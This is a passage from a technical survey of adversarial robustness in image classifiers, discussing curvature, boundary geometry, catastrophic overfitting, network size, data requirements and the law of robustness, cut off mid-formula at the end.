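CURE changes the slope as well as the curvature, so its results don't establish Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conclusion that lower curvature is what makes adversarial training work, rather than a by-product. Part of the loss curvature comes from the steepness of the correct class's lead and is present even when the boundary is flat. Training can shrink this part only by making the lead less steep or the network more certain of its answer. CURE measures curvature roughly along the gradient, where this part is largest.

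The local linearity penalty has the same side effect. Qin and colleagues proved that, apart from an approximation error,

$$|\delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p_y}},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If $p_y$ is 0.9, a $\gamma$ of 10 allows the gradient to predict a change in the loss of up to 4.7, but a $\gamma$ of 0.1 allows only 0.47. A loss that is nearly linear around an image must therefore also be nearly level there. This explains why a network trained to reduce $\gamma$ alone, with no explicit penalty on the slope, still reached 44.5% under their strongest attack.

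Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated the effect of curvature from that of gradient size. They divided the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, so that multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the result. They then proved that this normalised curvature is bounded by the curvature of each layer and how much the layers stretch distances. Their low-curvature networks use smooth units with trainable sharpness and limit the stretching in each layer, and training penalises both sharpness and stretching. A separate penalty on gradient size is optional.

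They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. All the networks in the table classified 76 to 77% of unaltered images correctly. The fourth column shows their accuracy against projected gradient descent with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.1, and the last column shows their accuracy against a stronger targeted attack from AutoAttack.

| Training | Slope of the loss | Normalised curvature | Projected gradient descent | Targeted attack |
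|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 22.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 52.5% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 55.2% |

The low-curvature method cut the curvature to about a quarter without reducing the slope, and it raised accuracy by only about two percentage points under either attack. The slope penalty raised accuracy by 24 and 28 points. CURE left more curvature than the low-curvature method, but it reduced the slope as much as the slope penalty did and made the network almost exactly as robust. So in this experiment, CURE's benefit is about what its effect on the slope alone would produce.

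The quadratic bound predicts a larger effect of curvature than the one observed. With the average slopes and Hessians that Srinivas and colleagues report and a gap of $\log 2$, it puts the low-curvature network's boundary about 1.7 times as far away as the normal network's. Accuracy under the weaker attack should then have risen to roughly 55%, but it rose only to 39.7%. This check is crude because it uses averages over many images, but the discrepancy is large.

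One reason may be that the normal network's curvature was mostly in tiny kinks. Its activation function was a smooth approximation of the ReLU with a very sharp bend, so the Hessian at a point can be huge even if the gradient hardly changes over the distance of an attack. Smoothing these kinks would lower the measured curvature without moving the boundary much. So the result is strong evidence against pointwise curvature as the cause of vulnerability, but weaker evidence against bends at the scale of an attack.

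Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, give a condition that includes bends at any scale. They use a loss equal to the highest rival score minus the correct score, so the gap $c$ is simply the lead. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction within a distance $\varepsilon$. No change shorter than $\varepsilon$ can fool the network if

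$$\frac{c - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|g\|} \ge \varepsilon.$$

A large lead, a small slope and a small departure from linearity are together enough for robustness. Flattening improves only the departure from linearity, and it cannot raise the left side above $c/\|g\|$. For large networks, $\omega$ can only be estimated from samples, so in practice the condition is a guide to robustness and does not prove it.

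### Smoother units

Changing the function that each unit applies to its input is another way to alter curvature. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) compared several such functions in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. They ranked the smooth functions by largest second derivative and confirmed that a higher value gave the network a larger input Hessian.

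Low curvature mostly reduced robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on training images but stalls or declines on test images. On CIFAR-10, a network with ReLUs had a robust accuracy of 82.5% on training images and 49.3% on test images. Replacing the ReLUs with SiLU, a smooth activation function with low curvature, lowered these figures to 56.2% and 48.9%. The gap shrank from 33 points to 7, but only because the network did worse on training images. On CIFAR-100, SiLU had higher robust test accuracy at the end of training, 24.3% against 18.8% for ReLU, but stopping training early raised the ReLU network's accuracy to 25.9%.

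Singla and colleagues even found that more curvature went with more robustness within a single family of activation functions. As the largest second derivative rose from 0.25 to 5, robust accuracy on test images rose from 45.2% to 50.6%. They tested only with 20-step projected gradient descent, but Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found a compatible pattern under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, across two network designs, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training.

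A network with too little curvature may be unable to fit the boundary the task requires. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline at high curvature to the sharpness of the loss as the weights change, which is different from its curvature as the image changes. They did only one training run per setting, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain, but their results do not support a rule that flatter is always better.

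### Similar loss, different robustness

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared two small convolutional networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One had trained with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value and the other with changes of up to 0.2. Durgule followed a 20-step attack on 3,000 images and recorded the loss at every step. The average loss rose similarly in both networks, ending at 0.39 in one and 0.44 in the other. But when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%.

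The loss curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. The experiment does show that the loss can behave similarly close to an image in two networks whose robustness differs greatly farther out. A curvature penalty applied over a short distance has the same limitation.

The gradients are another reason not to equate smoothness with robustness. At the first step of the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 in the more robust one. But unstable gradients can also weaken an attack, and Durgule did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. Part of the 68% may therefore reflect adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

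### Certificates from curvature

A limit on curvature can provide something that no attack can, a proof that the boundary is at least a certain distance away. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, work with the lead $F$ over each rival class instead of the loss. Let $g$ now be the gradient of $F$ at the image, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. In the $\ell_2$ norm, no change shorter than

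$$\frac{-\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2MF}}{M}$$

can make that rival win. This is the earlier bound with the lead in place of the gap, but $M$ holds over the whole input space, so the result does not depend on a quadratic approximation. The smallest value over all rivals is the certified distance.

The usual certificate is a distance of $F/L$, which assumes that $F$ can fall at its greatest possible rate $L$ all the way to the boundary, but the gradient at the image is often much smaller than $L$. With a lead of 1, a local slope of 2, an $L$ of 10 and an $M$ of 10, the usual certificate is 0.1 and the curvature certificate is 0.29. The curvature certificate remains larger until $M$ reaches 160.

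Low curvature also makes it possible to prove that an attack will succeed. If $2MF \le \|g\|^2$, some change of length

$$\frac{\|g\| - \sqrt{\|g\|^2 - 2MF}}{M}$$

is certain to reach the boundary. With a lead of 1, a slope of 2 and an $M$ of 1, the boundary must lie between 0.45 and 0.59 from the image. As $M$ shrinks, both limits approach $F/\|g\|$, or 0.5. Flattening pins down where the boundary is, but the lead and the slope determine how far away that is.

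The difficulty is finding a value of $M$ that is small enough to be useful. Entesari and colleagues build it up layer by layer. If $g_1$ is the part of the network up to some layer and $f_1$ is the next layer, then in the $\ell_2$ norm

$$M_{f_1 \circ g_1} \le L_{f_1} M_{g_1} + M_{f_1} L_{g_1}^2,$$

where each $L$ is a stretch factor and each $M$ a limit on how fast the derivative changes. For ten layers with an $M$ of 1 each, the limit for the whole network is 10 if no layer stretches distances, but about 524,000 if every layer can double them. Useful certificates therefore require training that keeps both quantities small. They also require smooth units, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every crease.

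### Gradient masking

A network can look robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 does not move the boundary, but a lead of 2 becomes 200, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about $e^{-200}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss vanishes and a gradient attack has no direction to move in. The distance guaranteed by Finlay and Oberman's condition stays the same, because the lead, the slope and the departure from linearity all grow by the same factor.

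An attack whose loss is the difference between two scores avoids this problem. Croce and Hein found that one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against projected gradient descent with the ordinary loss, but 0.00% with a loss based on score differences. For 13 of the 49 networks they tested, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

Masking can also come from a jagged loss, where the gradient is large enough to follow but changes so quickly that it points the wrong way after a short step. Local linearity rules out this kind of masking, because the gradient at the image correctly predicts the effect of every allowed change. It does not rule out the first kind, because a loss that is flat around the image is also linear there.

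### Catastrophic overfitting

Jagged losses can appear during training. Adversarial training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with ten steps, but it sometimes fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or rises.

This happens because the one-step attack assumes that the loss is linear. If it is, the attack finds the worst allowed change, and training on that change lowers the loss for every other allowed change too. If the loss can curve, training can lower it at the point the attack finds and leave it high elsewhere. For example, the loss could rise steeply halfway along the step and fall again by the end. This would satisfy the training objective, but a multi-step attack would find the peak.

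Qin and colleagues saw the connection with local linearity when they varied the number of attack steps in adversarial training. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0.0%. With four or more, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. CURE takes a single step in the same direction as the one-step attack, but it penalises the change in the gradient instead of training on the altered image. This produces real robustness because the penalty directly discourages the bending that would make the one-step attack fail.

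Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 by saving its weights every 100 batches. Between one checkpoint and the next, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step attack direction and the direction found by projected gradient descent fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The two directions would agree if the loss were linear, so this drop is a sudden loss of local linearity. In more closely spaced measurements, the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did. A weaker, three-step attack did not reveal the failure at all, since accuracy under it rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness to ten steps.

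Pan also compared the weights with their running average over recent training, which remained robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69 to 77% of the robustness. The one-step training loss therefore provides almost no signal for returning to the robust weights. Images on which the correct class had only a small lead tended to lose their robustness first.

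Some remedies change the attack and others change the loss. *SORA* (2026) reviews methods that start the attack from a random point, use larger noise, adapt the step size or encourage local linearity. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixels, and replaces the sign step with one based on a different norm. Networks trained this way reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 1.42 times the compute of plain one-step training. With the ordinary sign step, the same training setup collapsed in one of three runs.

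Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. Without the reset, the underlying training method, which penalises differences between the scores for unaltered and altered images, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The reset does not work for plain one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

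## Is a more complex boundary less robust?

Curvature describes a boundary near a single point, so it doesn't determine how complicated the whole boundary is. Some researchers suspect that ordinary networks are fragile because their boundaries are too complicated and wind too tightly around the training images. Others think these boundaries are too simple and would need to be more complicated to stay away from every image.

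Even the simplest boundary can be fragile. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are flat and still pass very close to the data. But a boundary can be complex by one measure and simple by another.

### Linear regions

One measure of a ReLU network's complexity is the number of linear cells in its input space. Balestriero and colleagues showed that a layer of $K$ ReLUs can create up to $2^K$ cells, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 units. Each later layer cuts these cells into smaller ones.

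The network cannot shape all these cells separately, because changing the weights of one unit moves the borders of many cells. The count also includes cells that the decision boundary never enters, and it does not measure how much the boundary bends from one cell to the next. The number of cells therefore reflects what a network could represent more than the shape of the boundary it has learned.

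### Connected regions

A class's region could be one large piece or many scattered fragments. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, by looking for paths that stay inside the region between pairs of images with the same label. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if that point is outside the region, moves it back in by the smallest possible change. It then repeats the procedure on each half of the path.

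The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. One image in each pair was an unaltered validation image. The other was either a second validation image with the same label, an image of something else altered to get that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path between the two images every time, and the paths were nearly straight.

This is further evidence against isolated pockets. If the network labels an altered photograph of a truck "puma", a path of images all labeled "puma" connects it to photographs of real pumas. The test checks only sampled points along each path, so it could miss a thin strip of another class. It also cannot rule out rare isolated pockets, but with 1,000 successes in a setting, the share of unconnected pairs in that setting is unlikely to exceed about 0.3%.

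A connected region can still have a complicated boundary. In a linear classifier, every region is convex, so any weighted average of images from a region stays inside it. In the ImageNet networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested, a random weighted average of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more usually did not. These regions are connected but not convex, and neither property determines how far an image is from the boundary.

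### Persistent homology

Persistent homology, a method from topology, describes shape in more detail than connectedness does. It grows balls around sample points and records when the balls merge into pieces, enclose loops or surround cavities. Features that persist over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the underlying shape. Researchers have used the method to compare decision boundaries for low-dimensional data.

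*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) argues that persistent homology breaks down in high dimensions because the distances between points become too similar. For random points in a unit square, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is about 48% of the average distance. In a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions, it is about 1%. Almost all the balls grown around the points then touch at nearly the same size, so few features persist for long.

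Real images are less uniform. For the CIFAR-10 training images, Burfitt and colleagues report that the difference between the largest and smallest distances is about ten times the smallest, so some pairs of images are about 11 times as far apart as others. They call this ratio small compared with 55.4, the longest distance possible in the cube, but that compares a ratio with a length. The amount of computation required is a stronger objection to using the method on large networks.

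### Boundary volume

Burfitt and colleagues propose measuring the volume of the decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 classifier's boundary is 3,071-dimensional and has a volume, just as a curve on paper has a length. A boundary that winds back and forth has more volume than a flat one in the same part of the input space.

Their method relies on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. Consider all points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a smooth surface of volume $A$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that this tube does not run into itself, the tube's volume is

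$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon A + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\varepsilon^3 k_2 + \dots,$$

where $k_2$ depends on the surface's curvature. For an ordinary sphere of radius 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the curvature term contributes only 0.3% of the total. The volume of a thin tube is therefore a good stand-in for the volume of the surface.

To estimate the tube's volume, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points and attack each with the fast gradient sign method. A point counts as inside the tube if a perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ changes its label. The sampling error does not depend on the number of dimensions, and with 100,000 points the standard error of the share inside the tube is at most 0.16 percentage points.

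They sampled around the training images and, separately, around the points where straight lines between training images of different classes cross the decision boundary. They also tried sampling the whole cube of possible images, but the results were too noisy to be informative.

The attack limits the $\ell_\infty$ length of a change, while Weyl's formula uses $\ell_2$ distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the ratio of the two distances to a random flat boundary is almost constant in high dimensions, so the choice between them would not matter. They give the ratio of $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ distance as about 0.80, which is impossible because it can never be below 1. Their printed result is missing a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and the correct ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 44.

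This slip does not affect comparisons between networks as long as the ratio stays the same. But the ratio for a trained network can be anywhere from 1 to 55, depending on how evenly the boundary's normal is spread over the pixels. A change in measured volume could therefore come from a change in the normals, or from vanishing gradients, which make the attack miss existing boundaries.

Dropout switches off random units during training. The experiments varied it in the last hidden layer, and the team trained ten networks for each setting. The table shows the results for convolutional networks, with the training algorithm in brackets.

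| Images | Dropout rate with least boundary volume near training images | Dropout rate with best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (SGD) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MNIST (Adam) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (Adam) | about 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (Adam) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The most accurate convolutional networks had close to the least boundary around their training images. But the boundary volume between classes mostly rose with dropout, so less boundary is better only near the images.

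Results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume near the training images fell steadily as dropout increased, and the best accuracy coincided with a maximum in the volume between classes. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy occurs at a turning point in one of the two measures. That rule is easy to satisfy, because a maximum or a minimum in either measure counts.

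All these comparisons concern accuracy on unaltered images. Burfitt and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy, so their results are evidence about generalisation, not about adversarial examples.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that they tested directly against robustness. Let $g$ be the difference between the probabilities that a network gives to two classes. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of a line between two inputs on which $g$ lies between two chosen values, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

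$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right].$$

Here $x(t)$ is a point on the line between $x_r$ and $x_s$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues usually used a training image as $x_r$ and an adversarial example made from it as $x_s$, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$. The thickness is then the distance over which the network goes from a tie to a fairly confident answer.

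For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and two classes, this distance is $1.95/\|w\|$ if the line is long enough. It depends on how steeply the scores change and not on where the boundary is, so doubling every score halves the thickness without moving the boundary. Thickness therefore describes the network's confidence around the boundary as well as the boundary itself.

Boundary thickness is still related to tilting. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class centres are at +1 and −1 on the first axis. Suppose the score must be at least 1 at the positive centre. If the boundary is tilted by an angle $t$, its weight vector must have length at least $1/\cos t$, so its thickness is at most $1.95\cos t$. This limit is 1.95 for an upright boundary and 0.034 for one tilted by 89 degrees. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that the thicker a linear classifier's boundary is, the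 less it can tilt in the worst case.

Among ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties, training lengths and data augmentation, those with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test images. The average distance to the boundary along an attack direction did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

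Networks whose boundaries were thickened without adversarial training were much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels, thickens the boundary because it trains the network to change its output gradually between images. But a mixup network was only 2.0% accurate under projected gradient descent at 8/255. Yang and colleagues thickened the boundary further by mixing images with pure noise, which they assigned to an eleventh class. This raised accuracy under attack to 11.7%.

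### Hard training images

A boundary may become complicated because it has to fit unusual training images. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) rank images by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, averaged over training. Images with a low average are typical of their class and easy to learn. Those with a high average tend to be atypical or mislabelled, and to lie near the boundary.

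The EasyCore method trains only on the easiest images. Compared with other ways of choosing a subset, it improved robust accuracy by up to 7% with ordinary training and up to 5% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, dropping the hardest 40% of training images also made networks more robust on easy images than training on the full set, but the attack in that comparison was weak, with a stated perturbation limit of a tenth of the usual 8/255.

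The evidence that hard images complicate the boundary comes from a toy dataset of 1,200 points in a plane. A network with 1.3 million parameters learned a visibly more winding boundary when trained on all the points than when trained on the easiest 720. Ramesh and colleagues measured robustness on real images, but not the boundary's shape. Selecting images with small gradients may also make the network's scores less steep, and in experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, a gentler slope mattered more for robustness than lower curvature.

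In the same study, however, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the 512 features of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18's last hidden layer, while an adversarially trained network needed more. So robustness seems to require a richer description of the images, even if leaving out hard images helps.

### Robustness and network size

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that a robust boundary has to be more complicated than an ordinary one because it has to separate the whole set of allowed changes around each point, not just the points themselves. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit in two dimensions, those sets are squares.

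Suppose one class has points at (0, 0.6) and (6, 0.6), and the other has a point at (3, −0.6). The horizontal axis separates the two classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, each point can move anywhere within a square centered on it, with sides of length 2. The three squares do not overlap, but no straight line separates the two classes of squares. A robust boundary has to pass below the left square, above the middle one and below the right one.

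Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of size by repeatedly doubling the width of a tiny convolutional network for MNIST. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained against projected gradient descent. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and their loss on adversarial examples kept falling as they grew. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

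Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better even without adversarial training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that this is real robustness. In its experiments, wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better, apparently because their gradients were smaller, but remained vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's stronger optimisation-based attack. Consistent with this objection, Paiton and colleagues' larger network had more distant boundaries only after adversarial training. Greater size seems to make a robust boundary possible, but the network still has to learn it through training.

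### Tasks where simple classifiers fail

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proved that robustness requires a more complex classifier in some artificial tasks. In one of them, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each of $n$ input coordinates equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier can add up the coordinates and output the sign of the sum. With $n = 100{,}000$, the sum averages $2{,}000y$ with a standard deviation of about 316, so errors are extremely rare.

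An attacker who can change each of 100,000 coordinates by 0.5 can shift their sum by 50,000. No linear classifier avoids this problem, but rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding removes the attacker's changes. The rounding makes the classifier nonlinear, so its boundary is no longer flat.

In Nakkiran's other example, a robust classifier has to be much more complex than an ordinary one. The input consists of random bits $z$ and one number that encodes the label. A small change to the input can erase that number, but the label is also a function of $z$ that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the number, while a robust one has to compute the function.

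These tasks show that complexity can be the obstacle to robustness, but they don't show that it is for photographs. They also suggest a different reason why robust networks lose accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist for the task, but not among the classifiers that researchers search through. Yang and colleagues connect this with ordinary training's tendency to prefer simple functions.

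### More data instead of more complexity

A network may also lack robustness because it was trained on too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The centres have length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size 1. If $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error.

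A robust classifier needs more examples. Averaging $n$ examples, after reversing the sign of those from the negative class, gives a weight vector equal to $\theta$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ per coordinate. The correct class's score is about $d$. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ can lower it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise contributes about $0.8\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,d/\sqrt{n}$ to that reduction. Keeping this contribution well below $d$ requires $n$ to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. At the largest $\sigma$ allowed, that means

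$$n \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever kind of classifier it produces. Their lower bound is smaller by only a factor of $\log d$.

Suppose $d$ is 3,072, $\sigma$ is 4.8, and every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1. Training on one example gives an error rate of about 1%, but an attack with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 raises it to about half. With ten examples, the error rate under the same attack is below 0.01%. The additional examples reduce the boundary's tilt from 78 to 57 degrees but leave it flat, so here robustness improves without any increase in complexity.

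For data whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues found that linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but that thresholding each coordinate first removes the need for the extra examples. Adding a thresholding step to a network also greatly reduced the number of training examples it needed to be robust on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. A more complex classifier can therefore sometimes reduce the amount of data needed for robustness.

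The clearest evidence that data can be the limiting factor came from CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained wide network classified almost all the training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. The network was large enough to learn a boundary that was robust on the training images, but that robustness did not generalize to new images.

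The additional data need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and cases where the attack changes the classifier's answer. Only the ordinary mistakes require labels to detect. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in similar Gaussian and binary models, more data can at first widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers in error on unaltered inputs.

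### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made the connection between size and smoothness precise. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope of a function anywhere in the input space. Their law says that a function with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions must have

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

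The symbol $\gtrsim$ hides logarithmic terms, a constant, and a factor that depends on how closely the function fits the noise. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions. For a network with 10 million parameters, the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000 \times 3{,}072}{10{,}000{,}000}} \approx 3.9.$$

Reducing this to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels takes only about as many parameters as there are examples, so fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many.

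The proof starts with a single function chosen independently of the data. In high dimensions, a function with gentle slopes takes nearly the same value at almost every input, so it cannot be close to +1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share. Up to constants, one of these shares is at most $e^{-d/L^2}$, and the chance that the function fits $n$ random labels is at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of roughly $e^p$ functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

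This argument depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average. Gaussian data and points on a sphere qualify, as do mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels are partly random, and the function fits them more closely than the noise should allow.
- The function depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.
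- The main theorem uses squared error and $\ell_2$ slopes, though a version covers other losses.

The bound is nearly the best possible. Placing a smooth bump at each training point fits all the labels with a slope bounded by a constant and uses $n(d + 1)$ parameters. Later work relaxes some of its assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a version for common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, such as classifiers, and examples that are not independent.

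The law is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution. The bound is only 0.07 for the CIFAR-10 example, so a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

The choice of dimension matters as much. Bubeck and Sellke expect $d$ to be the effective dimension of the data rather than the number of pixel values. If natural images have about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the bound for the same network is 0.32, and 1 million parameters would be enough for a slope of 1.

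Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results, a calculation they call highly speculative. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robustness emerged between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

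The law also limits only the steepest slope anywhere, which need not be near an image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope. Even a slope of 3.9 would be gentle. The law assumes inputs with a typical length of about 1, so a function with this slope takes a distance of at least 0.26 to fall from +1 to 0. That distance is several units on the scale of CIFAR-10 images, where the boundary of an ordinary network is typically about 0.1 away. The unknown constants make this comparison rough, but a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be the main reason ordinary networks have such close boundaries.

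### Flatter near the images, more intricate overall

Robust boundaries can be more complicated even though adversarial training makes them flatter, because broad bends can make a boundary much longer without curving it sharply anywhere.

The three points from the earlier example show this. Suppose ordinary training separates them with a slightly rippled line, $y = 0.01\sin(10\pi x)$. The ripples make it only 2.4% longer than a straight line, but its curvature reaches 9.9. The robust boundary, $y = -\cos(\pi x/3)$, goes around all three squares. It is 23% longer than a straight line, but its curvature never exceeds 1.1. It is also 1.49 away from each point, compared with about 0.6 for the rippled line.

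Paiton and colleagues measured a flattening of the boundary close to the images, which supports the local part of this account. The evidence that the boundary becomes more intricate elsewhere is indirect. The wrong labels near most images became more varied. For deer, the entropy of these labels, which is higher when they are more evenly mixed, rose from 1.41 to 1.98. Having more classes nearby creates more places where different parts of the boundary can meet, but it does not show that the boundary winds more between them.

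The boundaries between pairs of test images also became flatter, which is consistent with broad bends but does not show that they exist. A more direct test would compare boundary volume in ordinary and adversarially trained networks, both near the images and between classes.

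## Would any classifier in high dimensions be vulnerable?

Bubeck and Sellke's law assumes that the inputs have a form of concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set of substantial probability. Other researchers have used the same property to argue that every classifier must have adversarial examples, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. Their theorems hold only for certain input distributions, which probably do not include that of natural images. Results about the networks themselves avoid this problem but have others.

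### Concentration on a sphere

If a point is chosen at random on an ordinary sphere of radius 1, every height above or below the equator is equally likely, so only 10% of points lie within 0.1 of the equator. In $n$ dimensions, the height is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.045, so about 97% of points lie within 0.1 of the equator.

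The choice of poles is arbitrary, so the same is true of every way of cutting the sphere in half. A hemisphere and the points within 0.1 of it make up about 99% of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all the sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it. Any region that covers half of this sphere, however fragmented, therefore lies within about 0.1 of nearly every point.

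### From a small error rate to a nearby error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a study also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, used this geometry to connect a classifier's error rate with the distance to its nearest error. Their task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere. The mislabelled points are farthest from the rest, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. A cap with share $\mu$ starts at a height of about

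$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

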